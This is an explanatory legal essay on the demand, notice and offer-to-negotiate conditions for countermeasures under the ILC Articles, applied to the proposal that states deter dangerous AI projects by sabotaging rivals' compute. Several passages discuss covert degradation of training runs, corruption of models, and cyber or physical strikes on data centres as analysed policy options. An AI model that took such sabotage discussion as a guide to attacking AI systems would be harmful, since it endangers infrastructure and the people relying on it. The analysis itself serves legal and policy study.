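# Prior demand, notice and the offer to negotiate before countermeasures, and covert strikes on foreign AI compute

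## What countermeasures are, and how they might apply to AI sabotage

In international law, a countermeasure is a non-forcible act by which one State breaks an obligation it owes to another, in response to that State's earlier breach and in order to make it comply. The act would otherwise be unlawful, but the earlier breach excuses it. Lawyers call the earlier breach an internationally wrongful act, the State that committed it the responsible State, and the State whose right it breached the injured State. International law tolerates this self-help because most of its rules have no police force or compulsory court behind them. Strong States can easily abuse it against weak ones, so the law attaches conditions, including procedural ones that require the injured State to ask for compliance, announce its decision to take countermeasures and offer to negotiate.

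Since 2025 a group of writers on AI policy has argued that States can deter one another from building dangerous AI by threatening sabotage. The targets would be a rival's data, models and AI compute (the chips, data centres and supporting systems used to train and run models). Much of this sabotage would be covert, which at first seems hard to reconcile with the legal requirement that a State announce such action.

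### Countermeasure, retorsion, self-defence and punishment

Suppose a treaty lets the airlines of two countries land in each other's cities, and Country B shuts out Country A's airline. If A closes its airports to B's airline until B relents, A also breaks the treaty, but its breach is a countermeasure. A might instead recall its ambassador or end a voluntary aid programme. No rule obliges A to keep an ambassador in B or to give it aid, so these steps are retorsion, meaning unfriendly acts that breach no obligation and need no justification.

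Countermeasures are different from self-defence and punishment. If B's air force bombs A's airport, A may shoot the bombers down in self-defence, because Article 51 of the UN Charter preserves a State's right to use force against an armed attack. If B reopened its airports and paid for the losses, but A kept B's airline out for another year to teach it a lesson, A would be punishing B, which the law of countermeasures does not allow.

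A dispute similar to the airline story arose in 1978. France would not let Pan Am change to a different size of aircraft in London on its flights from the American west coast to Paris, and the United States moved to suspend Air France's flights to Los Angeles. The tribunal in the *Air Service Agreement* arbitration accepted the American response, although it was economically harsher than the French restriction.

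How an act is classified determines which procedure the State must follow. A State need not give warning before engaging in retorsion. A State acting in self-defence must report to the Security Council, but it need not first offer to negotiate with its attacker. Only countermeasures require a demand, notice and an offer to negotiate.

### The ILC Articles

Those duties are set out in the Articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts, which the International Law Commission (ILC), a UN body of legal experts, completed in 2001. The ILC Articles are not a treaty. The UN General Assembly's *Responsibility of States for internationally wrongful acts* (2025), a compilation of court decisions that refer to them, records that the Assembly only took note of the Articles and commended them to governments, without deciding their future.

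Courts cite the Articles anyway, because much of the text sets out customary law, the rules that bind States because States generally follow them and accept them as law. Without the Articles, a judge would have to piece together the customary rule on proportionality from old awards and diplomatic notes. In a 2002 dispute over American restrictions on Korean steel pipe, the World Trade Organization's Appellate Body acknowledged that the Articles are not themselves binding, but relied on the one about proportionality because it considered the principle customary. The International Court of Justice had drawn on the Commission's unfinished draft in its 1997 judgment on the Danube dams that Hungary and Czechoslovakia had agreed to build.

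But court citations do not make every Article customary law. The United Kingdom's *Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2025), a speech to the General Assembly's legal committee, described the text as part codification and part proposal for new law. The United States Mission to the United Nations' *Statement at the 80th General Assembly Sixth Committee* (2025) acknowledged that States rely on many of the Articles as an authoritative guide but added, without naming them, that certain ones go beyond existing custom.

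Both governments oppose turning the Articles into a treaty because they fear that negotiation would unsettle the rules that States already accept. Others want a treaty for certainty, according to the United Nations' *Responsibility of States for internationally wrongful acts*, a summary of the committee's debate. The Assembly's latest resolution, dated 15 December 2025 in the United Nations' *Sixth Committee (Legal)* list, did not settle the matter, and the next discussion is due in 2028.

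### Article 52 and the other conditions

Article 52(1) requires an injured State to take three steps before countermeasures. It must call on the responsible State to stop the breach and repair it (the demand), tell that State that it has decided on countermeasures (the notice of decision), and offer to negotiate. Under the Commission's commentary, a State may take these steps close together or even at the same time.

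Paragraph 2 makes an exception for urgent countermeasures that an injured State needs to preserve its rights. The commentary gives the example of freezing foreign bank accounts. The responsible State can empty them within a very short time, so giving notice first might leave the injured State with nothing to freeze. By its wording, the exception lifts only the duties of notice and negotiation, so the duty to make a demand still applies.

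Under paragraph 3, the injured State may start no new countermeasures, and must suspend existing ones without undue delay, once the wrongful act has ceased and the dispute is before a court or tribunal with power to bind both States. A pending case does not oblige the injured State to stop while the breach continues. The reasoning is that such a court can normally order provisional measures, which are interim orders that protect the parties' rights until judgment, so the injured State no longer needs to protect itself. Under paragraph 4, these limits do not apply if the responsible State fails to carry out the court procedure in good faith, for instance by not appearing or by ignoring an interim order.

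A State that has done all this still faces limits of substance:

- There must be a prior wrongful act, and a State that mistakenly believes in one answers for its mistake (Article 49).
- The measures must target the responsible State, and they do not excuse a breach of any third State's rights (Article 49).
- Their purpose must be to induce cessation and reparation, the wrongdoer's duties to end a continuing breach and make good the injury (Article 49).
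- They must be reversible as far as possible, so that normal legal relations can resume (Article 49).
- They must be proportionate to the injury, in light of the gravity of the wrong and the rights at stake (Article 51).
- They must not involve the threat or use of force (Article 50).
- They must end once the responsible State has complied (Article 53).

### The proposal to deter AI projects by sabotage

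The best-known case for sabotage as a deterrent is *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, March 2025). Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation; Eric Schmidt once ran Google; Alexandr Wang then ran the data company Scale AI. A State that first built superintelligence, AI vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks, might dominate its rivals, or might lose control of it and endanger everyone. *Superintelligence Strategy* argues that rivals would disable the project before it matured rather than wait to see which happened, and that if every government expected this, none would risk racing to build superintelligence. It calls the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age.

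The paper describes the threat as an escalation ladder that starts with espionage, followed by covert degradation of a rival's training runs, open cyberattacks on data centres or power plants, physical strikes, and wider hostilities. Hendrycks and colleagues think physical strikes are probably unnecessary. They want States to explain the ladder to each other in advance, so that nobody mistakes a limited act for the start of a war. But they also value some cyber operations because these leave few traces and cause little diplomatic fallout. A government could publish its general policy and still keep each operation secret.

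Supporters of AI sabotage justify it as self-defence. Iskander Rehman and colleagues charged that threats of sabotage are unilateral and coercive, and Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) replied in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that the bid for total dominance is the aggression. They expect international norms to shift once governments grasp the stakes, but current law offers less support for this argument. Self-defence requires an armed attack or, on a wider reading, an imminent one, and training a model is not obviously either.

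The law of countermeasures requires only a prior wrong, but even that condition may not be met. Hendrycks and Khoja describe MAIM as pre-emption, which need not wait for a wrong, and whether AI development breaches any rule at all is contested.

Strategists also had not settled by late 2026 whether the threats would work. Rehman and colleagues had objected that the threat may not deter a State, because it loses about as much by halting its project as by having a rival wreck it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, warned that if AI projects became well protected against hacking and other sabotage, deterrence would depend solely on the threat of missile attack, which they consider dangerously unstable.

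In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (October 2026), Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung still found it unclear whether cyberattacks could stop a rival's programme. They found it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over seemingly harmless research, but did not rule it out, especially if one side's AI were visibly improving itself very quickly.

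### Armed strikes

Legally, an operation's effects matter more than its rung on the ladder. A missile, drone or bomb strike on a data centre is a use of force, which can never be a countermeasure. Article 2(4) of the UN Charter forbids States to threaten or use force against each other, and Article 50 of the ILC Articles bars countermeasures that breach that ban. Suriname's navy once ordered an oil rig working for Guyana's licensee out of disputed waters, and Suriname later defended the threat as a countermeasure. An arbitral tribunal rejected the defence in 2007, calling it well established that countermeasures may not involve force.

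A minority view is slightly more permissive. Bruno Simma, a judge of the International Court of Justice, argued in a separate opinion in 2003 that a State may meet small-scale force with proportionate defensive force. Even this would apply only if the other side had used force first.

Giving notice therefore could not make an armed strike lawful. Article 52 sets out the steps a State must follow when it takes permitted countermeasures, and Article 50 does not permit countermeasures that use force. Giving notice might even add a second violation, because a notice announcing an unlawful bombing would itself be a threat of force, which the Charter also forbids.

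The draft treaty *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) provides for "Protective Actions" against States that pursue superintelligence, with narrowly targeted airstrikes as a last resort. Such a treaty could supply the rule that a rogue project breaks, but an airstrike would still need another legal basis, such as self-defence or a Security Council mandate.

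At the start of March 2026, after the United States and Israel had attacked Iran, Iranian drones damaged three Amazon data centres in the Gulf. Amazon said that drones had directly struck two sites in the United Arab Emirates and that one had landed near a third in Bahrain (Fortune, 2026). The strikes disrupted about 60 of its cloud services, according to The Record's *Iranian drone strikes hit Amazon data centers in Gulf, disrupting cloud services*. They also disrupted banking, payments and delivery apps across the region. Kahn (2026), in *Iran’s attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain*, described the attack as apparently the first deliberate air strike on data centres in a conflict.

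Iran's Fars News Agency said that Iran had deliberately targeted the Bahrain site to identify the role such centres play in supporting the enemy's military and intelligence work. That is a wartime reason, so any legal defence of the strikes would have to rest on self-defence and the laws of war. The strikes would not qualify as countermeasures because they were forcible. Their target would also be a problem, since the buildings were in the Emirates and Bahrain, while Iran's dispute was with the United States and Israel.

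### Cyber operations

A cyber operation can also amount to force. Many governments and scholars compare its scale and effects with those of an ordinary weapon. By this test, code that burns out a data centre's power equipment is treated like a small bomb. The usual precedent is Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged centrifuges at an Iranian nuclear plant. The exact threshold is uncertain, but an operation designed to destroy hardware on a large scale would probably cross it, and Article 50 would then rule it out as a countermeasure.

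Temporary disruption is the kind of sabotage most likely to qualify as a countermeasure. An operation might, for example, take a data centre offline for a week and leave it working as before. Few governments would call that force, and the State carrying it out can end it by stopping. If the disruption breaches an obligation, such as the duty not to intervene in another State's affairs, it needs a legal excuse, which the law of countermeasures might provide. But some disruption may breach no obligation. Britain, for example, denies that respect for sovereignty is a separate rule that forbids cyber operations. On that view, a minor disruption could be retorsion, and Article 52 would not apply.

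Corruption of data or models is harder to classify. Nothing breaks physically, but a tampered model may be worthless, and ending the operation does not repair it. States have not agreed on whether a loss of data alone can count as force. Even if it cannot, the damage may be impossible to undo unless the victim has a clean copy and can identify it. According to the commentary, it is acceptable for some effects to outlast a countermeasure, but irreparable damage could amount to punishment.

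Secrecy can also defeat the purpose of a countermeasure, which the law allows only to pressure a state into complying with its obligations. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that training runs are unpredictable even without sabotage, which gives an attacker cover. A government that blames bad luck for a disappointing model is under no pressure to comply.

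## The demand to stop the breach and repair it

A government can give way to pressure only if it knows what the other side wants it to change. Article 52(1)(a) of the ILC Articles therefore says that a state must make a demand, which older texts call by its French name, *sommation*, before taking any countermeasure. The demand need not mention countermeasures, because the state announces them separately in the notice of decision.

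### Who sends the demand and what goes into it

Article 52 takes the details of the demand from Article 43, the general rule on how one State raises a claim against another. Under Article 43, an injured State that wants to hold another State responsible must give that State notice of its claim. When Country B shuts out Country A's airline, A's government must notify B's government, and a letter to B's airline would not count.

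The injured State is not always obvious. If B breaks a treaty between only A and B, A is injured. Where many States share an obligation, a breach does not necessarily injure all of them under Article 42. The International Law Commission's published commentary (2007) gives the example of illegal pollution on the high seas, which injures the particular States whose beaches it fouls. A breach of a disarmament treaty can injure every other party, because each one disarms on the condition that the rest do too. States with only a general interest in an obligation may also call for compliance, and they must follow Article 43 when they do. The Commission left open whether they may also take countermeasures, which is controversial.

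The injured State must call on the responsible State to comply, and under Article 43(2) it may also specify what that State should do to end a continuing breach and what form reparation should take. A might ask B to readmit its airline by the first of the month and to pay for the cancelled flights. If B had already reopened its airports, only the request for payment would remain. The Commission encourages such precision because a government can settle more easily when it knows what would satisfy its opponent.

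B does not have to accept A's list. An injured State can insist only on what the law already requires, so if the treaty entitles A's airline to one flight a day, A cannot demand three and treat B's refusal as a breach. A State also cannot turn a rival's AI project into a breach by demanding that the rival close it.

The injured State has more freedom over reparation. It can usually choose between restitution, which restores the earlier situation, and monetary compensation. Germany stopped asking for the return of a factory at Chorzów and sought payment instead, and Finland eventually settled for compensation in its dispute with Denmark over a bridge across the Great Belt. But a State may not accept compensation and leave the breach unresolved if the breach concerns people's lives or liberty, or a people's right to self-determination.

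A State that leaves a claim out of its demand can lose that claim. In the *Russian Indemnity* case, Russia's embassy repeatedly asked Turkey for a sum matching the capital of a loan, and never mentioned interest or damages for delay. Turkey paid the sum, and the tribunal later held that Russia had abandoned every other claim arising from the loan. A government drafting a demand would be wise to list everything it wants, or at least to reserve its other claims.

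A demand can also come too early. When a State takes up a claim on behalf of its citizens or companies, they must often try the courts of the responsible State first, and under Article 44 their government cannot invoke responsibility until they have. The rule covers only available and effective remedies, so a company need not bring a case that local law obliges the judge to dismiss.

### Form, confidentiality and earlier exchanges

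The claim need not take any particular form or even be in writing. The International Law Commission describes responses to a breach ranging from an unofficial and confidential reminder to a formal protest and consultations. It adds that governments raise claims at different levels, depending on how serious the claim is and how good relations are between the two States. So an ambassador could raise the claim in a private meeting.

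The Commission mentions a confidential reminder as one way to react to a breach, but does not say that such a reminder is always enough to allow countermeasures. Still, neither Article 43 nor Article 52 requires the demand to be public, and only the government that must answer the claim needs to know of it. A confidential demand should therefore be valid if it identifies the claim, calls for compliance and reaches someone who can act for the responsible State.

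The Commission's main example of flexibility is a case that the Pacific island of Nauru brought against Australia over mined-out phosphate land. Australia objected that Nauru had waited too long. Nauru became independent in 1968, but its president did not write formally to the Australian prime minister about the claim until October 1983, and Nauru sued only in 1989. The International Court of Justice let the case proceed. According to press reports, Nauru's first president had raised the claim in his independence day speech, and it had come up again in dealings with Australian ministers. The Commission concludes that Australia's knowledge of the claim through Nauru's own communications was enough, even though some of the evidence of those communications came from newspapers.

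That is a lenient standard, but the Court was deciding whether Nauru had lost its right to sue, not whether it could retaliate. It also took account of relations between the two countries. A government planning countermeasures against a hostile State would be rash to rely on a speech, because it acts at its own risk and may have to prove to a tribunal that it made the demand. A dated note is better evidence than a diplomat's memory of a conversation.

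Countermeasures are exceptional and can do serious harm, so the responsible State should first have notice of the claim and some opportunity to respond, according to paragraph 4 of the Commission's commentary to Article 52, reprinted in the chapter *Countermeasures*. By the time a government considers countermeasures, the two sides have usually been negotiating for a long while. In that case, the injured State has already made its claim and does not have to repeat it.

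This shortcut presumably works only if the earlier talks were about the same breach. If B closed its airports last night, B would not know from years of general talks about aviation that A considers the closure unlawful, so A has to raise it with B.

The Commission sets no minimum time for a reply. The injured State may send the demand and the notice of its decision together, but it must take the countermeasure afterwards. A demand that arrived a minute before the countermeasure would literally come "before" it, as Article 52 requires, but would leave the responsible State no real opportunity to respond.

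### The Naulilaa award

The requirement to make this demand is older than the ILC Articles. Germany lost an arbitration over its 1914 attacks on Portuguese Angola partly because it had not made such a demand first. Portugal was still neutral in the First World War at the time of the attacks.

That October a German district governor named Schultze-Jena came to the Angolan border from German South West Africa, now Namibia, to arrange food imports and a postal link. His interpreter barely knew Portuguese. On 19 October a Portuguese lieutenant took him and two German officers to the fort at Naulilaa. They were to travel on from there to see the local commander, but the Germans had understood that he would be at the fort. When he was not there, they grew suspicious, refused to go further and got on their horses. The lieutenant seized Schultze-Jena's bridle. According to every eyewitness except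 the interpreter, Schultze-Jena then pointed his carbine at the lieutenant, who ordered his men to fire. Schultze-Jena and both officers died, and the Portuguese interned the interpreter and a German soldier.

The German colonial authorities called it murder and did not contact the Portuguese. By 28 October they had decided on a military expedition, and between 31 October and 18 December their troops attacked six Portuguese forts and posts, including Naulilaa.

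After the war Portugal claimed compensation, and Germany replied that the attacks had been lawful reprisals, the older name for self-help of this kind. Three Swiss arbitrators, Alois de Meuron, Robert Guex and Robert Fazy, decided the case in July 1928, in a decision published as *Arbitrage entre le Portugal et l'Allemagne* (1929). Following recent legal scholarship, including German work, they defined a reprisal as an act of self-help by which an injured State, after an unsuccessful demand, responds to a breach of international law.

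The arbitrators first found that Portugal had committed no wrong to which Germany could respond, because the deaths resulted from bad interpreting, some imprudence by Schultze-Jena and an unlucky gesture. That was enough to defeat Germany's defence, but they also held that the six attacks were out of all proportion to the incident and that Germany had made no demand. They called each of these further reasons decisive.

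Germany argued that it had made such a demand by radio. For several nights the governor of South West Africa had sent uncoded news of the "assassination" to the German wireless stations. Germany maintained that these broadcasts were also a message to Angola, and amounted to a demand that the Portuguese explain themselves and release the two prisoners. The arbitrators disagreed, because German officials passing news to one another were not making a demand of Portugal. The Portuguese also seemed never to have received the messages, and would have found no demand in them if they had.

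The governor also said that he had not dared to send an envoy because the Portuguese might kill or capture the man. The arbitrators answered that envoys are inviolable, and that a German border post could easily have arranged for one to deliver a letter.

Portugal had done nothing wrong, so Germany would have lost even if it had properly demanded redress. On the arbitrators' reasoning, Germany would also have lost if the killings had been unlawful, because it attacked without first asking for redress. The English digest of the award, *Portugal v. Germany* (1932), therefore lists the need for earlier attempts to secure redress as one of the points decided.

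The facts also show that a demand gives the other state a chance to explain itself. The governor of Angola had ordered an inquiry into the shootings, and it cleared the lieutenant. A German letter would have reached a government that was already investigating and could have given its account. The Germans might not have believed it, but they would have learned that there was another version of events.

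The award has a weakness as a precedent for modern countermeasures. The arbitrators derived the demand requirement from the principle that only necessity can justify force, and countermeasures may no longer involve force. One could therefore argue that the requirement lapsed when armed reprisals became unlawful. For the demand, the Commission's commentary relies on the *Air Service* arbitration and the International Court of Justice's judgment on the Danube dams instead of this award. Both cases concerned peaceful measures.

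### The Danube dams

In 1977 Hungary and Czechoslovakia agreed by treaty to build a joint system of dams, locks and power stations on the Danube between Bratislava and Budapest, and to share the costs and the electricity equally. A dam at Dunakiliti, in Hungary, would send water down a bypass canal to a large power station at Gabčíkovo, in Czechoslovakia. A second dam and a smaller power station would be built downstream at Nagymaros, in Hungary.

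By the spring of 1989 the works around Gabčíkovo were nearly complete, but Hungarians had begun to worry about the cost and the environmental damage. Hungary suspended work at Nagymaros on 13 May, stopped preparing to close the river at Dunakiliti in July, and abandoned the Nagymaros dam on 27 October. It later defended these decisions on the ground of ecological necessity.

According to the International Court of Justice's *Case Concerning the Gabcikovo-Nagymaros Project (Hungary / Slovakia)* (1997), Czechoslovakia protested immediately and gave the Hungarian ambassador a statement of its position on 15 May, two days after the first suspension. The prime ministers met later that month and again in July, without result.

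A Czechoslovak diplomatic note of 30 October 1989 went much further. It offered talks on technical and ecological guarantees if Hungary immediately resumed preparatory work at Dunakiliti. The two sides could initial the technical principles within two weeks and sign an agreement by the end of March 1990. Czechoslovakia was also willing to limit the power station's release of stored water at times of peak demand, the method of operation that worried Hungary most, and to allow fifteen more months for Nagymaros. If Hungary continued to break the treaty, Czechoslovakia would build a provisional substitute on its own territory.

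The note identified the breach, specified the conduct that would end it, and set a timetable. This was more than Article 43 requires of a demand. The note also warned of a unilateral response almost three years before Czechoslovakia diverted the river.

The substitute was called Variant C. It would dam the Danube at Čunovo, where both banks belonged to Czechoslovakia, about ten kilometres upstream of Dunakiliti. Hungary learned in September 1990 that this was one of seven options, and the only one that could go ahead without Hungarian cooperation. By then a new Hungarian government was calling the whole project a mistake, and in February 1991 it sent Czechoslovakia a draft agreement to end the treaty.

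Talks failed in April and July 1991. On 30 July the Slovak prime minister told the Hungarian prime minister that the Slovak and federal governments had decided to go ahead with a provisional solution. Hungary protested. Czechoslovakia replied in August that it would still carry out an agreed plan if Hungary proposed a concrete one based on the treaty.

Construction at Čunovo began openly in November 1991, while the two governments kept exchanging letters and meeting. In January 1992, Czechoslovakia offered to stop if a committee of experts found that the ecological harm outweighed the benefits. Hungary would not accept a study while construction continued, and Czechoslovakia would not suspend the work. In May, Hungary declared the treaty terminated.

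On 5 August Czechoslovakia told the Danube Commission, the body that oversees shipping on the river, that it would start cutting off the flow on 15 October, and gave the location to the metre. It began to close the riverbed on 23 October. Within days, 80 to 90 per cent of the Danube's water was running into the canal that fed Gabčíkovo.

Czechoslovakia split at the end of that year, and Slovakia inherited the dispute. Slovakia mainly argued before the Court that Variant C was lawful because it came as close to the original treaty as Hungary's refusal allowed. It suggested only as a fallback that the diversion could be a countermeasure.

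The Court found that Hungary had broken the treaty by abandoning the works, and that Czechoslovakia had broken it by operating Variant C. It then examined, in paragraphs 82 to 87 of the judgment, whether Hungary's breach excused Czechoslovakia's:

- **A prior wrong by the target.** The measure had to respond to an earlier breach by another State and be directed against that State. The Court found that it did and was.
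- **A demand.** The injured State must have called on the wrongdoer to stop its wrongful conduct *or* to make reparation. The Court found it clear from the facts that Czechoslovakia had asked Hungary many times to resume performance of the treaty.
- **Proportionality.** The effects must be commensurate with the injury, taking account of the rights in question. Here the defence failed. Czechoslovakia had taken sole control of a shared river and deprived Hungary of its fair share of the water, with continuing effects on the ecology of the Hungarian bank.
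- **Purpose and reversibility.** The aim must be to induce compliance, and the measure must therefore be reversible. The Court did not decide whether Variant C met this condition, because the diversion had already failed on proportionality.

The Court's second condition was a call to stop the breach or repair it, whereas Article 52(1)(a) refers to all of the wrongdoer's obligations, which normally include both. This slight difference did not matter here because Czechoslovakia wanted the dams. Hungary had offered compensation, but money would not have brought it back to work on them.

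The Court also distinguished preparing a measure from taking it. From November 1991 to October 1992, Czechoslovakia was building on its own territory and could have abandoned the works if the two sides had agreed. The Court held that Czechoslovakia was entitled to build them and that its breach began when it dammed the river. Applied to Article 52, this suggests that a State need not wait for an answer to its demand before making lawful preparations, as long as it has not yet broken an obligation of its own.

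The Court's conditions do not include notice of the decision or an offer to negotiate. Their absence is only weak evidence that they are not required, because Czechoslovakia had announced its decision in writing and repeatedly offered talks, so a ruling on either duty would not have changed the outcome. Still, the Court included the demand, although it was equally undisputed. The judgment therefore directly supports requiring a demand but leaves open whether the other two duties apply.

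In *Dissenting Opinion of Judge Vereshchetin*, the judge named three basic conditions for countermeasures: a prior wrong, necessity and proportionality. He did not list a demand, but he wrote that Czechoslovakia had respected "the obligation to negotiate prior to taking countermeasures", and pointed to the long run of fruitless talks since May 1989. He therefore treated prior negotiation as an obligation, though the majority had not mentioned it.

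Vereshchetin disagreed with the majority over proportionality and would have upheld Variant C. Czechoslovakia had spent 2.3 billion dollars on the project by May 1989, according to Slovakia, while Hungary had put no figure on its losses from Variant C. He thought the Court should have compared the two sides' economic losses, environmental effects and water rights separately. He also considered the diversion reversible, citing a 1992 expert report that most of the structures could in theory be removed for at least 30 per cent of what they cost to build.

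The disagreement matters little for the demand requirement, because neither the majority nor Vereshchetin suggested that Hungary had lacked warning or a chance to answer. The majority found the measure unlawful, despite three years of requests, because it took too much of the river's water.

### Three messages

Suppose B has closed its airports to A's airline in breach of their treaty, and A has not yet raised the matter. A's foreign ministry is considering three messages.

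The first is a general protest, in which A's ambassador tells B's foreign minister that A deplores B's "unfriendly attitude" in aviation. The message goes to the right government, but on its own it probably fails because it neither alleges a breach nor asks B to do anything. It might be enough if the closure were the only aviation dispute between the two countries and B's minister replied that the airports would stay shut. The Nauru case supports such leniency about form, but A must still make a claim that B can recognise. A could avoid the argument by adding two sentences to the protest.

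The second is a public warning to all States that A will respond to any interference with its airlines. Even if newspapers report it widely, A is stating a policy and has not called on B to reopen its airports. If A issued the warning before the closure, B had not yet committed a breach that it could stop or repair. An escalation ladder like the one Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to explain to one another in advance would fall short for the same reason.

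A demand can be made in public, so the warning fails for other reasons. A could make a valid demand in a televised speech if it named B, identified the closure and called for an end to it, provided that B's government learned of the speech. Anyone with a receiver could hear Germany's radio messages in 1914, and they failed because Germany did not ask Portugal for anything in them.

The third message is a confidential note from A's government to B's. It identifies the closure and the treaty article that A believes B has broken, asks B to readmit the airline, and claims compensation for the cancelled flights. This is a valid demand even if B rejects the claim or A turns out to be wrong about the treaty, though if A is wrong, any countermeasure would be unlawful because B committed no prior wrong. Once the note arrives, A has done what Article 52(1)(a) requires and need only give B some opportunity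 to reply before acting.

A can keep such a note secret from the press and from every other State, but not from B, because a State has to make a claim in its own name. If B's airport computers failed a week later, B would already know that A had a motive.

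## Notice of the decision and the offer to negotiate

Country B learns from a demand what Country A wants, but not what A will do if B refuses. B's ministers may read the note about the closed airports as a mere complaint and ignore it. Article 52(1)(b) therefore also requires A to give notice of "any decision to take countermeasures" and to offer to negotiate.

The Commission requires notice because, according to the commentary that *Countermeasures* reprints, countermeasures can have serious consequences for the target, which should have a chance to reconsider when it faces them. After the demand, B has to consider whether it has broken the treaty. Once it receives the notice, it also has to consider whether keeping A's airline out is worth losing its own flights. Even a government that is sure of its legal position, or indifferent to it, may change course at that point, and then A never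 has to break an obligation of its own.

A must announce a decision. Diplomats often write that their government "reserves its right" to take appropriate measures, but that phrase only keeps the government's options open, so it should not count as notice. A conditional decision should count. If A writes that it will close its airports to B's airline on the first of the month unless B reopens its airports to A's airline, A has already decided, and only B's compliance will stop it. A notice meant to make B reconsider almost has to be conditional.

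The offer to negotiate gives B an alternative to complying with the demand or refusing it. B may believe the treaty allows the closure, or it may have closed the airports over a safety problem that the two governments could fix together.

### How long the injured State must wait

A may send the notice together with the demand. The countermeasure has to come later, but the Commission set no minimum interval. A fixed number of days would not suit every dispute, since a minister can reopen an airport in an afternoon but a parliament may need weeks to repeal a law.

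A rough test, based on the purpose of the notice, is whether the people who can end the breach have enough time to learn of the decision, weigh it and act. An hour's notice late on a Sunday night would not give them that time.

A must offer talks, but they need not fail before it acts. B may decline them, and if B accepts, A may still act while they continue. The Commission dropped a ban on countermeasures during good-faith negotiations from its final text, as the chairman of its Drafting Committee explained in a 2001 statement. Under such a ban, B could have kept its airports shut and avoided countermeasures by prolonging the talks. The Commission wanted its text to follow the case law, and the leading case on this point is the arbitration over Pan Am's flights to Paris.

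### Pan Am's flights to Paris

A 1946 aviation treaty and a 1960 exchange of notes allowed American airlines to fly from the west coast to Paris via London. Pan Am had flown the route on and off until March 1975. On 20 February 1978 it told the French civil aviation authority that it would resume the service on 1 May, with six flights a week in each direction. Passengers would change in London from a Boeing 747 to a smaller Boeing 727. This switch, which airlines call a "change of gauge", would have let Pan Am make the best use of its fleet, according to *Retaliation or Arbitration—or Both?* (1980), an article on the dispute.

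The arbitrators in the United Nations' *Case concerning the Air Service Agreement of 27 March 1946* (1978) considered a treaty that had rules for changes of gauge in France and the United States but did not mention changes in a third country such as Britain. France thought this omission prohibited such changes, and the United States thought it permitted them.

France refused to approve the plan on 14 March. On 22 March the American embassy in Paris asked the French foreign ministry to reconsider, and the two governments argued for several weeks. France reserved its right to take appropriate measures. Pan Am started flying anyway. On 1 and 2 May French police wrote reports on what they considered unlawful flights, but on 3 May they surrounded the 727 at Orly airport and told the captain to return to London without letting off passengers or unloading freight. Pan Am then suspended the service.

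The next day the United States proposed binding arbitration, on the understanding that Pan Am could fly in the meantime. This went beyond the treaty, whose arbitration clause provided only for an advisory report.

On 9 May the Civil Aeronautics Board, the American airline regulator, issued the first of two orders, which required Air France and another French airline, UTA, to file their schedules. Under its rules on retaliation, known as Part 213, the Board could require this of a country's airlines if it found that their government had impaired the treaty rights of American airlines. A later order could then stop some of their flights. The two French airlines asked the Board and the American courts to suspend the first order, without success, and complied on 30 May.

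Meanwhile, on 13 May, the French embassy in Washington had answered the American proposal. It accepted arbitration in principle, but objected that the United States had acted before direct negotiations were exhausted, and proposed such negotiations. It also warned that further unilateral measures would harm the French airlines and start a second dispute over legality and compensation.

The Board's second order, issued on 31 May, required Air France to stop its three weekly flights between Los Angeles and Paris via Montreal from 12 July, for as long as France kept out Pan Am's service. The President had ten days to stay or disapprove the order and did neither. France therefore had six weeks' warning of which flights it would lose and when.

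Legal experts from the two governments met in Washington on 1 and 2 June, in Paris at the end of the month, and in Washington again on 10 and 11 July. On 11 July, the day before the ban was to start, they signed an agreement to arbitrate. It required the Board to cancel its orders immediately, so Air France lost no flights, and it let Pan Am operate a limited number of flights during the case.

The two sides disagreed about whether the threat had produced this result. France told the arbitrators that the United States had kept the orders in place during the talks to make France accept a binding decision, a fast timetable and the interim terms. The United States replied that France had also wanted a quick, binding answer.

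The dates do not settle the matter. France accepted arbitration in principle before the second order, but agreed to a binding decision only on the eve of the ban. The arbitrators did not examine how the agreement came about, because neither government had asked them to. If France was right, the United States used its notice to win a concession that the treaty did not require, even though countermeasures may aim only at cessation and reparation.

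### Countermeasures during negotiations

The United States chose Thomas Ehrlich as an arbitrator, and France chose Paul Reuter. Willem Riphagen, a Dutch scholar who later reported to the International Law Commission on State responsibility, presided. In December 1978 the tribunal held by two votes to one that an American airline could change gauge in London. It held unanimously that the United States had been entitled to take its measures, although the parties had agreed that this second answer would be only advisory.

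France had argued that retaliation was lawful only if the two States had no other legal channel, and the treaty supplied one. France had also argued that the United States should not have retaliated before making a formal request and being refused.

The tribunal started from the principle that, under international law, each State judges its own legal position towards others. If a State considers that another has broken an obligation, it may respond with countermeasures, within the limits on armed force and unless a treaty provides otherwise. The tribunal then asked whether States give up this right when they accept a duty to negotiate.

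The arbitrators were tempted to hold that negotiating States have a general duty, based on good faith, not to make their dispute worse. They did not reject that idea, but they looked at what the duties to negotiate in this case required. The UN Charter obliges States, in very general terms, to seek a peaceful settlement. The 1946 treaty went further, requiring regular consultation between the two countries' aviation authorities and further consultation once a dispute had arisen. The tribunal concluded that neither the treaty nor general international law prohibited countermeasures.

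The tribunal reasoned from the purpose of countermeasures, which are supposed to restore equality between the parties and encourage them to keep negotiating. After the flight turned back at Orly, France already had what it wanted. Pan Am was out of Paris and Air France was still flying to Los Angeles, so delay put pressure on the American negotiators but not on the French. A ban on the Los Angeles flights would have given both sides a reason to settle. On this view, a countermeasure can help negotiations along, and a rule against using one during talks would favour whichever side had acted first.

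The arbitrators also recognised that one countermeasure may provoke another and so worsen the conflict. They wrote that a State taking countermeasures should be betting on the other side's good sense, not on its weakness, and should act with great moderation while making a genuine effort to resolve the dispute. But the tribunal declined to lay down a rule against countermeasures during negotiations, especially where the State taking them also offers a procedure that could speed up a settlement. The United States had made such an offer on 4 May. The tribunal thought speed particularly valuable in aviation, because a disturbance in one part of the network can have wide and unforeseeable effects.

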